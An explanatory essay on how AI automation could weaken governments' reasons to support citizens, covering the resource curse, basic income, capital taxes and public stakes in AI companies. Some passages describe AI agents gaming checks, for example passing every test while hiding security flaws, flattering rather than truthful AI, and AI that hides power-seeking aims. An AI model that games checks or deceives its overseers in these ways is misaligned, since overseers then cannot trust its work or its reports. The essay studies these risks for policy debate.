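The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued in "Coercion, Capital, and European States" (1990) that European rulers gave their subjects rights largely because they needed soldiers and money for war. Peasants could hide their grain or revolt, and merchants could move their wealth abroad, so bargaining often raised more than force did. Rulers accepted parliaments, courts and eventually pensions in exchange for taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that a state that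 got its money from AI companies and its security from machines would have much less reason to bargain.

Several episodes fit Tilly's account. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, after many who couldn't vote had fought in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries with mass armies in the First World War raised their top tax rates far more than other countries did. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the much older example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Power became less concentrated with the use of iron, which was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men.

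Military service can't fully explain why governments support their citizens. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the most generous welfare states. Rich countries' social spending rose from about 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 21% in 2024, although Britain and the United States had ended conscription by 1973. But all these governments still needed workers and taxpayers. In the 2025 fiscal year, personal income tax and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue, and corporate tax about 9%.

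### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that "powerful actors", such as states and large companies, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People make them money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI can do all the work, the first reason disappears. Powerful actors then "lose their incentives to invest in people", which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

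The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than one would expect. Some of these countries are rentier states, which live mainly on resource income instead of taxing their people. Their rulers gain little from good schools, because an educated population adds little to oil revenue. Like oil, AI takes enormous capital to develop, is controlled by a few companies and states, and can bring in money without most of the population.

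Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so a ruler has some reason to prepare people for other work, and even an oil state needs engineers, soldiers and clerks. AI could keep improving and replace all of them. Drago and Laine answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by asking who would fund the schools. They add that a country which taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind one that let them reinvest the money.

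They also suggest watching where governments get their revenue to tell when the curse is taking hold. They report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By this measure, the United States was far from being a rentier state in 2025.

The change could be abrupt, because mass job loss would cut tax revenue just as more people needed help. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from wages, and spends $40 billion on benefits and $60 billion on everything else. If wages halve and the benefit bill doubles, it raises $60 billion and needs $140 billion. AI companies are the obvious source of the missing $80 billion. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects governments to strike a deal with those companies, which would give the companies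 a say in what the government funds. Carvalho also argues that industrial countries built welfare states to head off revolution, and that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer depended on workers. He presents this as an unlikely worst case.

### What oil does to governments

The comparison with oil states depends on the evidence for the resource curse. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even at similar levels of income. A government that barely taxes people faces fewer demands from them, and oil money can pay for a large security force.

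However, oil dependence may result from bad government. Suppose two countries each produce $10 billion of oil a year. The first has $90 billion of other output, so oil makes up 10% of its economy. A civil war has cut the second country's other output to $10 billion, so oil makes up half. The war made the second country poorer and more dependent on oil, which could make oil look like the cause of its poverty. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte that supports this explanation. They found that countries with more resources in the ground tended to grow faster and have better institutions, and that conflict and weak institutions made countries dependent on resources.

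Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid the problem by comparing each country with its own past. Comparing Venezuela before and after an oil boom is fairer than comparing it with Denmark, which differs from it in many ways besides oil. Using records going back to 1800, Haber and Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic.

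Andersen and Ross replied that a change in the 1970s is hard to see in the long record. Foreign companies had kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil differ before and after this change, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980.

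The dispute continues, but most specialists now accept that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. So the oil evidence gives citizens of a dictatorship more reason to worry about AI revenue than it gives citizens of a democracy. The 1970s also suggest that the effect depends on who collects the money. If AI companies kept nearly all their profits, the government would not become a rentier state, though it might become weak compared with the companies.

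### Norway, Botswana and Alaska

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, when it already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a free press. It taxed the oil companies heavily and saved much of the proceeds in a public fund that was worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian in 2025, according to Drago and Laine.

Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966, and geologists found diamonds there a year later. The state took over mineral rights from the tribes and came to own half of the main mining company. It spent much of the diamond money on roads, schools and clinics, and for three decades Botswana had one of the world's fastest-growing economies. Economists often also credit older traditions for this success, such as public assemblies where people could criticise their chief. But the benefits did not protect the San, a small and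 poor minority. In 2006, the High Court ruled that the government had unlawfully removed San people from their land in the Kalahari.

Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund. It abolished its income tax in 1980, so it depends on ordinary residents' taxes even less than Norway's government does. Alaskans could still vote, appeal to federal courts or move to another state.

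Equatorial Guinea shows what can happen without such protections. Between 1995 and 2014, it and Oman each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year, and autocrats ruled both countries. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, attribute much of the difference to fear, because Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion when he came to power and had to win people over.

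Some of these protections would carry over to an AI economy. Countries that are democracies when AI revenue arrives would start with elections, courts and a press, as Norway did with oil. They could also set up funds in advance. Taxing AI would be harder than taxing oil, because AI companies can often move their profits to countries such as Ireland, while oilfields can't be moved. This would matter most for countries that use AI but have no large AI companies. The threat of revolt would probably carry over least well. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make uprisings easy to spot and defeat.

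Norway and Botswana also still needed their people. Most Norwegians have jobs outside the oil industry, and their taxes pay for much of the state. These countries show that good institutions can handle a huge windfall, but not whether such institutions would last for generations in a country where almost nobody worked.

### When everyone lives on transfers

Duvenaud expects politics to change even if people receive a basic income. If it were their only income, he told 80,000 Hours, the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their own group more, so many people would become something like full-time activists. Governments would face constant pressure from whichever group was winning, and Duvenaud thinks they would eventually find ways to shut citizens out. Kulveit and colleagues add that people who depend on the state for income may hesitate to protest against it,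 which gives the state leverage over them.

Pensioners are a partial test of this question. Andrea Campbell found in "How Policies Make Citizens" (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older people unusually active in politics, and that poorer pensioners were especially active in defending it. This fits Duvenaud's prediction that people fight for the payments they live on. But the system has survived about 90 years, and its recipients' activism has made it more secure.

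Alaska's dividend is a less reassuring example. The state calculated it by a formula for more than three decades, until the governor cut it by about half in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the legislature could set the amount, and legislators have argued about it almost every year since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising much larger dividends, then tried to cut funding for the state university and other services deeply. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Because everyone gets the same amount, Alaskans mostly argue over its size and what else the state should fund. A universal income would probably limit lobbying by separate groups in the same way, as long as nobody could change who was eligible.

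The more dangerous question may be who qualifies for support. Kuwait provides its citizens with housing support, public jobs and other benefits, and since 2024 it has stripped tens of thousands of people of citizenship. In Duvenaud's scenario, AI systems might also claim support, and some people might find them more sympathetic or deserving than unemployed humans, or even regard reserving benefits for humans as discrimination. Suppose 100 million people share $3 trillion a year, so each receives $30,000. If the government admits 900 million digital beings on equal terms, each recipient gets $3,000. If the digital beings can also vote, they have 90% of the votes. Their number could keep growing, because software can copy itself.

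A fixed budget would cause problems even if only humans qualified. If a group made up 1% of recipients and doubled in size every generation while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, it would be a majority after seven generations. Duvenaud worries that payments per person would reward whoever multiplied fastest. Wiblin said that a lasting basic income would probably need limits on reproduction or on which new beings could qualify. Such limits would give the state a great deal of power over people's lives.

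### Votes do not depend on jobs

About four in ten American adults have no paid job, and they can vote like anyone else. If everyone lost their jobs, a party that promised to cut off support would be asking nearly all voters to make themselves destitute. The vote is a powerful protection as long as elections decide who governs.

Duvenaud doubts that governments would always keep supporting these people. Today, the plotters of a coup need many soldiers to obey them, and if someone announces on the radio that they are the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it's true. With an automated army, control might depend on a few people with administrator access. Strikes would also stop working as a way to resist. Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Why automating human labour will break our political system* that power could become extremely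 concentrated even without a coup, leaving elections in place but making them matter much less.

One reply is that hardly anyone's power rests on physical strength. The owner of an AI company relies on courts and police to enforce their legal ownership. If voters' rights became worthless because voters couldn't fight, most shareholders' rights should too. AI might also make formal rules more reliable, because a government could build military systems that refuse illegal orders. This is a good reason to doubt that democracy must collapse once people stop working, but it depends on someone designing the military systems that way and letting others check them.

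Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that states would have less reason to put citizens first. But if AI systems do what people want, he expects power to pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, and he sees little reason why they would lose it too. That group could still tax AI income heavily and share it out, and much would depend, for a family with no capital, on whether it wanted to.

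Rich societies already support people who will never work. The best evidence that they do so out of generosity is their support for people born with severe disabilities, many of whom have never paid income tax and may never vote. But this group is small enough for everyone else to support.

The pandemic showed how quickly governments could pay people who couldn't work. American child poverty, on a measure that counts government benefits, fell to 5.2% in 2021, largely because of emergency payments. Congress then let an increase in the child benefit expire, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. Voters tend to favour people they think are trying to work. From January 2027, many adults will have to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. If there were no jobs, voters might stop supporting such conditions, since nobody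 could blame the unemployed for being idle.

### Sixteen doublings

Generosity should also become cheaper relative to wealth as the economy grows. Giving $500,000 to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $4.1 quadrillion. For that to be 1% of American billionaires' wealth, their wealth would have to grow from about $6 trillion in 2024 to $410 quadrillion. That is about a 70,000-fold increase, or roughly 16 doublings.

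Saez and Zucman (2026) report that American billionaires' wealth has more than doubled since 2019. Sixteen doublings would take 112 years at one every seven years, or 16 years if AI made wealth double every year. Giving a larger share, or to fewer people, would greatly reduce the time needed.

| Share of billionaires' wealth given away | Doublings before everyone on Earth gets $500,000 | Doublings before every American gets $500,000 |
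|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 5.8 |

The doublings have to be in what money can buy. Some of the increase since 2019 came from inflation and some from investors paying more for the same companies, and neither provides more food or housing. Even after real growth, $500,000 might not buy a home in a popular city.

The calculation shows what billionaires could afford, but someone would still have to choose to pay. Many billionaires have promised to give away most of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills, by signing the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates launched in 2010. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, calculated in 2025 that the original American signatories who were still billionaires had become 166% richer since 2010, after inflation. Many had given away large sums, but their fortunes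 had grown by more than they gave.

Governments could tax billionaires to pay for this support. Saez and Zucman estimate that Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed 5% annual tax on American billionaires' wealth would raise about $4.4 trillion over ten years, or roughly $1,300 a year for each American. Billionaires could afford it. If their wealth would otherwise double every seven years, it would still grow by about 5% a year after the tax. But recent policy has moved in the opposite direction. *America’s wealthiest billionaires got $698 billion richer this year* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that the ten richest Americans gained this $698 billion as President Trump's tax policy promised them a further windfall.

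People in other countries would have even less influence over the decision. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and the nearly 80% of the world's people who live elsewhere can't vote for the governments that would tax those companies. In 1970, rich countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid, and the United Nations set them a target of 0.7%. Their income per person has more than doubled since then, but in 2024 they still gave about a third of 1%, compared with the 21% of GDP they spent on social support at home. A constant share of a growing economy is still more money, and if growth were fast enough, even a third of 1% could end poverty.

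## Could this happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted?

The goodwill of billionaires and officials matters only if they stay in charge. Of all the parts of the argument, researchers disagree most sharply about whether they would. Suppose AI companies solve alignment, so that every AI system reliably does what its owner wants. Some researchers think this would leave a small group of people with nearly all the power. Others think even this group could lose control.

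### Power for a few

Tom Davidson makes the sceptical case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that the profits would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Those owners' AI systems could invest the money as skilfully as anyone else's. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among copies could leave them with little to save, and governments could tax more than half of what they earned.

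Owners could also ask their AI systems to warn them. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all lose power if each had a truthful adviser far more intelligent than any person. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to prevent this, and all would have strong selfish reasons to do so. He guesses that a future in which everyone is disempowered even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

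Davidson also does not think that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could get for themselves.

### Two firms and two obedient agents

Kulveit, Duvenaud and their co-authors argue that it could, because competition can lead to an outcome nobody wants even when every owner gets what they ask for. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and some producers would rather make something better but would lose their audience if they did. Giving each producer an obedient AI wouldn't solve this, because the market would still reward clickbait.

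The same thing can happen with control over money. Suppose two wholesalers, A and B, share a market that yields $10 million a year in profit. Each has an AI agent that buys stock, and an employee approves every purchase. Each owner values this control at $2 million a year. But approval takes a day, so if only one firm drops it, that firm's agent can buy instantly, get all the best deals and take the whole market. The table gives the yearly value of each outcome to each owner, in millions of dollars.

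| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A: 7, B: 7 | A: 0, B: 10 |
| A drops approval | A: 10, B: 0 | A: 5, B: 5 |

Each owner is better off dropping approval, whatever the other does. So both drop it and get 5, although they would have got 7 if both had kept it. Neither agent has disobeyed or lied. If either owner asked their agent for advice, an honest agent would recommend dropping approval.

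A legal rule could change the outcome. If the government fined firms $6 million a year for buying without approval, each firm would keep requiring approval whatever the other did. A $4 million fine would work only if each firm expected the other to comply. The rule would also have to cover foreign competitors, or they would take the market. The two firms could sign a contract with similar penalties, but competition law might forbid it.

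Davidson expects rivals to cooperate even without such a rule, because they would face the same choice repeatedly. If B dropped approval, A could do the same the next year. B would gain $3 million once and then lose $2 million every year, which is worthwhile only if B values a dollar next year at less than 60 cents today. But A can retaliate only if it survives. If it goes bankrupt in the first year, B keeps the whole market. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for a few large states than for firms in a crowded market.

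The example also falls far short of human disempowerment. The owners lose something they value at $2 million, but they still own their firms and collect the profits. An agent that did what its owner wanted would mostly buy what the staff would have approved. For people to lose much more, competition would have to make owners give up something more important than staff approval of purchases, or harm people outside the firms, for example by raising the price of land and electricity.

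One of Kulveit's co-authors replied to Davidson that powerful people might knowingly make a much worse trade. Someone could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI act freely. Each person who accepted such a deal would make it harder for others to compete without one. Davidson answered that an owner with aligned AI could instead hand control to a system that represented their interests. But the co-author's main concern was that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI. Competition would then stop people from using safe AI even after someone knew how to build it.

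### Whom would the AI obey?

Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" instead meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought.

An AI that works for a government also has to serve somebody in particular. If it serves the state as an institution, Kulveit expects the people nominally in charge to end up rubber-stamping the AI's decisions. He compares this to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects taxes in the king's name even though the king now has little say in them or in how the government spends them. If the AI serves the president personally, a republic becomes more like a dictatorship.

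Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's instructions, and why an AI devoted to the state would neglect the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. Another reader objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender than like gradual disempowerment. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, James II fled the country in 1688, and later monarchs knew what could happen if they resisted.

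Davidson also wrote the strongest argument he could against his own view. In this story, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt their models for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering models that are truthful on subjects where the truth makes the companies look bad. The few people who still listen to truthful AI control less than 1% of the world's wealth. Countries can't make reliable agreements. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of the other country's AI to be sure of its intentions, and the other country would refuse because the inspector might pass on its secrets.

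Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want accurate advice.

### Work that nobody can afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes another possibility, between obedience and rebellion, in which agents score well on every measure their owners use but don't quite do what the owners want. An agent might write software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. Finding the flaw would take an expert several weeks, so nobody looks. The agent has used computing power and money to make something that counts as output but may be worthless or harmful.

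The model calls these wasted resources X_A:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of work that agents do, and s_v is the share of it that people can afford to check. τ (tau) measures alignment, from 0 for agents that ignore what people want to 1 for agents that do exactly what people want. If either τ or s_v is 1, none of that work is diverted from what people want.

The model then subtracts the leak from investment:

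change in capital = Y − C_Y − X_A − δK

Y is output, C_Y is what people consume, and δK is the capital that wears out. Catalini and colleagues call this a predator-prey model because the leak takes resources that people would otherwise consume or invest. The name is loose, because predators in nature starve when they run out of prey, which lets the prey recover, and this equation has no such mechanism.

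Suppose τ is 0.9, and people have time to check 600 units of work a year. The number of agents then doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by agents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that people check | 60% | 30% |
| Leak | 40 | 140 |
| Output | 500 | 560 |
| Consumption | 350 | 350 |
| Capital that wears out | 100 | 100 |
| Change in capital | +10 | −30 |

Output has grown by 12%, so the economy seems to be booming, but it is using up its machines and buildings faster than it replaces them. Catalini and colleagues expect such an economy to fail suddenly, when the hidden faults come to light.

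The economy stays stable if the leak does not grow faster than productivity and each extra agent adds more than it wastes. The second condition sets a minimum level of alignment, τ. Suppose a fully checked unit of agent work adds 0.1 units of output. When people check 60% of the work, an extra unit adds 0.06 on average and wastes 0.4 × (1 − τ). It breaks even when τ is 0.85, so agents with a τ of 0.9 add more than they waste. When people check only 30%, the extra unit adds 0.03 and wastes 0.7 × (1 − τ), so the break-even τ rises to about 0.96 and the same agents waste more than they add.

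Catalini and colleagues expect the share of AI work that gets checked to fall unless society invests heavily in checking. Companies can add computing power much faster than they can train experts. Automating junior jobs also removes the work that turns people into experts, and experts' corrections become training data for the AI that replaces them. Using one AI to check another may cost less than using experts, but similar systems tend to miss the same mistakes.

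Firms also have too little reason to check. Suppose checking a task costs $10 and prevents a 2% chance of $1,000 in damage, or $20 on average. Checking is worthwhile overall, but a firm that would pay only 30% of the damage saves just $6 on average, so it skips the check. The firm would have reason to check if it were liable for all the damage or had to buy insurance priced on the risk.

The model probably understates the value of unchecked work. In the break-even formula, such work adds nothing to output, even though most work by an agent with a τ of 0.9 would presumably be useful. No one has measured τ for a whole economy.

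The model partly supports Davidson's claim that disempowerment requires misalignment, since there is no leak when τ is 1. But it also suggests that a little misalignment could be enough, even if no AI seeks power. Davidson doubts that this middle state would last long. Davidson argues that millions of AI researchers working more than 100 times as fast as people would either solve the remaining problems or turn out to be hiding something, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. This objection is strong if people can recognise a good solution when an AI offers one. If checking the research takes more resources than they have, the middle state could last much longer.

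### Could people take control back?

Davidson thinks much of the work on this problem can wait. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas people could watch gradual disempowerment happen, understand it better than they do now and use AI to fix it. His argument fails if people permanently lose their influence before they act. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a high estimated probability of permanent loss doesn't show that it has happened. Showing that would require explaining why people had no realistic way to regain their influence.

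*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how people could lose control of government even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Governments focus mostly on visible crises, and human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside AI. Each time officials skip that deliberation, they lose some of the experts and habits they would need to overrule the AI later. Once expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than any agency can justify while the AI seems to work well. People still vote and pass budgets, but they no longer understand the decisions well enough to change them.

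In Sahoo's simulation, governments reach this point within 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to challenge decisions and reserving attention for important problems delays it to between 25 and 35 years. These dates depend on assumptions about a society that doesn't exist yet, so they are weak evidence of when this might happen. The loss of expertise is a more credible part of the argument, since organisations lose skills they stop using, though they sometimes rebuild them after a disaster, at great expense.

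Humanity also has no central authority that could order a change of course. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's loss of control as the cumulative result of many local, often sensible decisions to delegate. They add that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tended to fail in different ways and at different times. That protection would weaken if most of those parts came to rely on the same few AI systems.

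Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would fight it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but say little about what might counteract these losses. Jedlička asks for an account of the social mechanisms involved, which would have to include whatever made the loss permanent. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same from 1830. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Countries also differ. The European Union may protect workers better than the United States does, and China's government can restrict AI companies more tightly. Jedlička therefore expects many outcomes instead of one "global and permanent" loss.

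This is a fair criticism of any account in which people just watch. American voters' rejection of data centres in November 2026 suggests they won't. But the machine-breakers lost after the British government sent in thousands of soldiers, and Jedlička admits the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. One mechanism he lists could even make disempowerment harder to reverse: early choices can become very expensive to undo, as when a British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge new lines would use. A society that had rebuilt its banks, courts and power grid around AI might find it just as hard to switch back, though early rules that kept people in charge could be equally hard to undo.

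### Do institutions serve people now?

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today. Some critics think this is too generous. In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that average citizens' opinions had almost no independent effect after accounting for the wishes of rich people and organised interest groups. Later researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these questions, and that the rich got their way on only about 53% of the rest.

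Critics also doubt that the public would notice a slow loss of influence. The share of American adults in the lowest literacy groups rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics.

If these critics are right, people have less influence to lose and could lose it sooner. The criticism fits Duvenaud's view quite well. He told 80,000 Hours that people's control over their governments is already very weak, so he doesn't expect it to protect them once governments no longer need their citizens. The criticism is a bigger problem for Davidson's hope that people would respond in time.

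### People who own no AI company

The dispute between Davidson and Kulveit may matter less to the couple who lost their jobs to software than it does to researchers. If Davidson is right, somebody will have the power to support the couple but may choose not to. If Kulveit is right, even leaders who want to help may be unable to without falling behind their rivals.

Obedient AI would protect the couple only if it obeyed them, and Duvenaud doubts that governments would allow this. Nearly everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but a government might also stop it from helping them organise an effective protest. Officials could then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had "hobbled civilian versions".

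In the economy that Catalini and colleagues describe, the couple might find work checking what AI produces, but only if they already had the right experience. They would benefit from cheap services but also share the damage when hidden faults surfaced. The firms that had skipped the checks would keep the profits.

The couple would have the most control over their future in Jedlička's account. They could join a union or a political movement, and where they lived would make a large difference. But they would have to organise while strikes could still work, before most people had lost their jobs.

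## What could keep people supplied if they are no longer needed?

Most proposed remedies protect one of the four channels. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, would replace wages with public money. Universal basic capital (UBC) would give everyone a share in income-producing property. Other proposals would guarantee necessities directly or keep AI systems from gaining control of resources. Nearly all of these remedies depend on governments keeping their promises to people whose work they no longer need.

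### Who pays for a basic income

No country has adopted a permanent universal basic income, but researchers have run many trials. In "The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income" (2024), Eva Vivalt and co-authors studied 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. That is a drawback while the economy needs workers, but it would hardly matter if machines did all the work.

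An equal payment to everyone doesn't by itself narrow the gap between rich and poor, as Growiec and colleagues point out, so a lot depends on who pays for it. Suppose one person earns $20,000 in wages and another receives $200,000 from shares. A 50% tax on wages raises $10,000, enough to give each person $5,000. The worker ends up with $15,000 and the shareholder with $205,000. A 10% tax on income from shares raises $20,000, enough to give each person $10,000. The worker then ends up with $30,000 and the shareholder with $190,000.

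The UBI also has to keep up with the economy. If it rose only with consumer prices while the economy grew by 18% a year, average income would be 27 times as high after 20 years and the UBI would buy no more than before. Recipients could probably still afford food, but they would have little chance of outbidding anyone for land. Growiec and colleagues suggest tying the payment to income from capital. They expect owners to lobby for slower increases, and the payment would fall whenever profits did. Basing it on average profits over several years would soften the falls.

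The most common objection to UBI is its cost. The couple who lost their jobs to software would need $18,000 a year per family member to cover their old spending. Paying that to every American would cost about $6.2 trillion a year, more than the $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in 2025. A fully automated economy could be many times larger, and a UBI would replace some existing benefits. But if people lose their jobs well before the economy grows that much, governments will have to start with smaller payments or help only those who need it.

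*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) favors using the gains from AI to guarantee everyone a job, for example in education or environmental restoration, over paying a UBI. It raises the concern that a UBI would give people financial security but leave them without a purpose. With guaranteed jobs, people would still earn wages, but the state would pay them, so workers would depend on it as much as UBI recipients would.

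### What to tax, and when

Under full automation, nearly all income would come from chips and robots, so Growiec and colleagues conclude that taxes on physical capital would matter most. A tax on AI use, often called a token tax after the small pieces of text that language models process, could reduce inequality more at first because so few people own AI companies. But its effect would shrink as AI services became a smaller part of the economy. If they fell from 10% of national income to 0.1%, the revenue from a 20% tax would fall from 2% of national income to 0.02%.

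Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose taxing consumption first and capital later in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. As long as people do most of the consumption, a constant consumption tax reaches everyone who spends money, wherever the money came from. A 25% consumption tax works like a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth, because $125 now buys what $100 used to. It doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Taxes on computing hardware and robots would discourage companies from building them, so they would mostly delay those taxes. They would tax AI tokens only when households use them.

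Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so a consumption tax takes more of it. Returning the revenue in equal payments to everyone would more than reverse this. With a 25% tax, someone who buys $20,000 worth of goods pays $5,000, and someone who buys $200,000 worth pays $50,000. If the revenue is split equally between them, each gets $27,500 back. But owners who reinvest nearly everything would pay very little, and AI systems that spent their money on more chips might pay nothing.

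For that situation, Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which an AI system owns all the capital and people live on the taxes the government collects from it. They compare the capital to a growing tree that people harvest. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. The table shows why a much higher rate could backfire. It assumes the AI system starts with $100 trillion, growing by 20% a year before tax.

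| Year | Revenue from a 4% tax | Revenue from a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.8 trillion | $60 trillion |
| 3 | $6.4 trillion | $21.6 trillion |
| 5 | $8.5 trillion | $7.8 trillion |
| 10 | $17.2 trillion | $0.6 trillion |

The 4% figure depends on the model's assumptions. With the same growth rate but a stronger preference for even consumption over time, the best rate is about 11%. The model also assumes that people spend all the revenue. If a government could invest as well as the AI system did, it would do better to take much more at the start and keep it as capital. Finally, the model assumes that a government could still tax an AI system that owned the whole economy.

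Long before then, owners could move their capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues expect that high capital taxes would need international cooperation, because companies would otherwise use tax havens. Land can't be moved abroad, but land and other natural resources earn too little today to pay for a generous UBI. The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" (2026) instead proposes that countries cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them in closely monitored zones, and pay the proceeds to citizens. The permits would be harder to evade than a tax on profits, but the major powers would have to agree on a cap and trust one another to keep to it.

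### Shares that nobody can sell

UBC would give people the capital itself, or at least a right to its income. The payment would then grow with the capital, with no need for indexing. Under one proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies would hand part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid paying by moving its headquarters. This rule would work less well if AI companies came to sell mainly to one another.

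Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares. If the couple owned shares worth $40,000 that paid $2,000 a year, they would probably sell them when they fell behind on rent, and without wages they could not buy them back. The rule would also have to stop people from borrowing against the shares.

Ownership can quickly become concentrated if people are allowed to sell their shares, as it did in Russia. In 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. People could sell the vouchers, and many did, often for less than $20. When Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional corporations but barred them from selling. The restriction still applies unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. But most Alaska Natives born after the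 settlement got shares only if they inherited them or their corporation's shareholders voted to issue more, so a lasting scheme would need a rule for newborns.

One drawback of a ban on selling is that someone who urgently needs an operation couldn't sell their share to pay for it. They would still receive the income from it, and public healthcare would meet some of these needs. A future legislature could also lift the ban, perhaps with the support of people who wanted the money now.

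The United States has a small programme that resembles UBC. Under a 2025 law, the government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents open an account, and the account invests in American shares. The deposit would grow to about $3,400 by age 18 if the shares earned 7% a year after inflation, and to about $26,600 if they earned 20%. But account holders can start withdrawing the money at 18, so the people who most need lasting capital may be the first to spend it.

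### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed much larger public holdings. US Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would take half of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Sanders's Senate office argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that this would share the wealth and give the public votes and board seats. Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June and it went to committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

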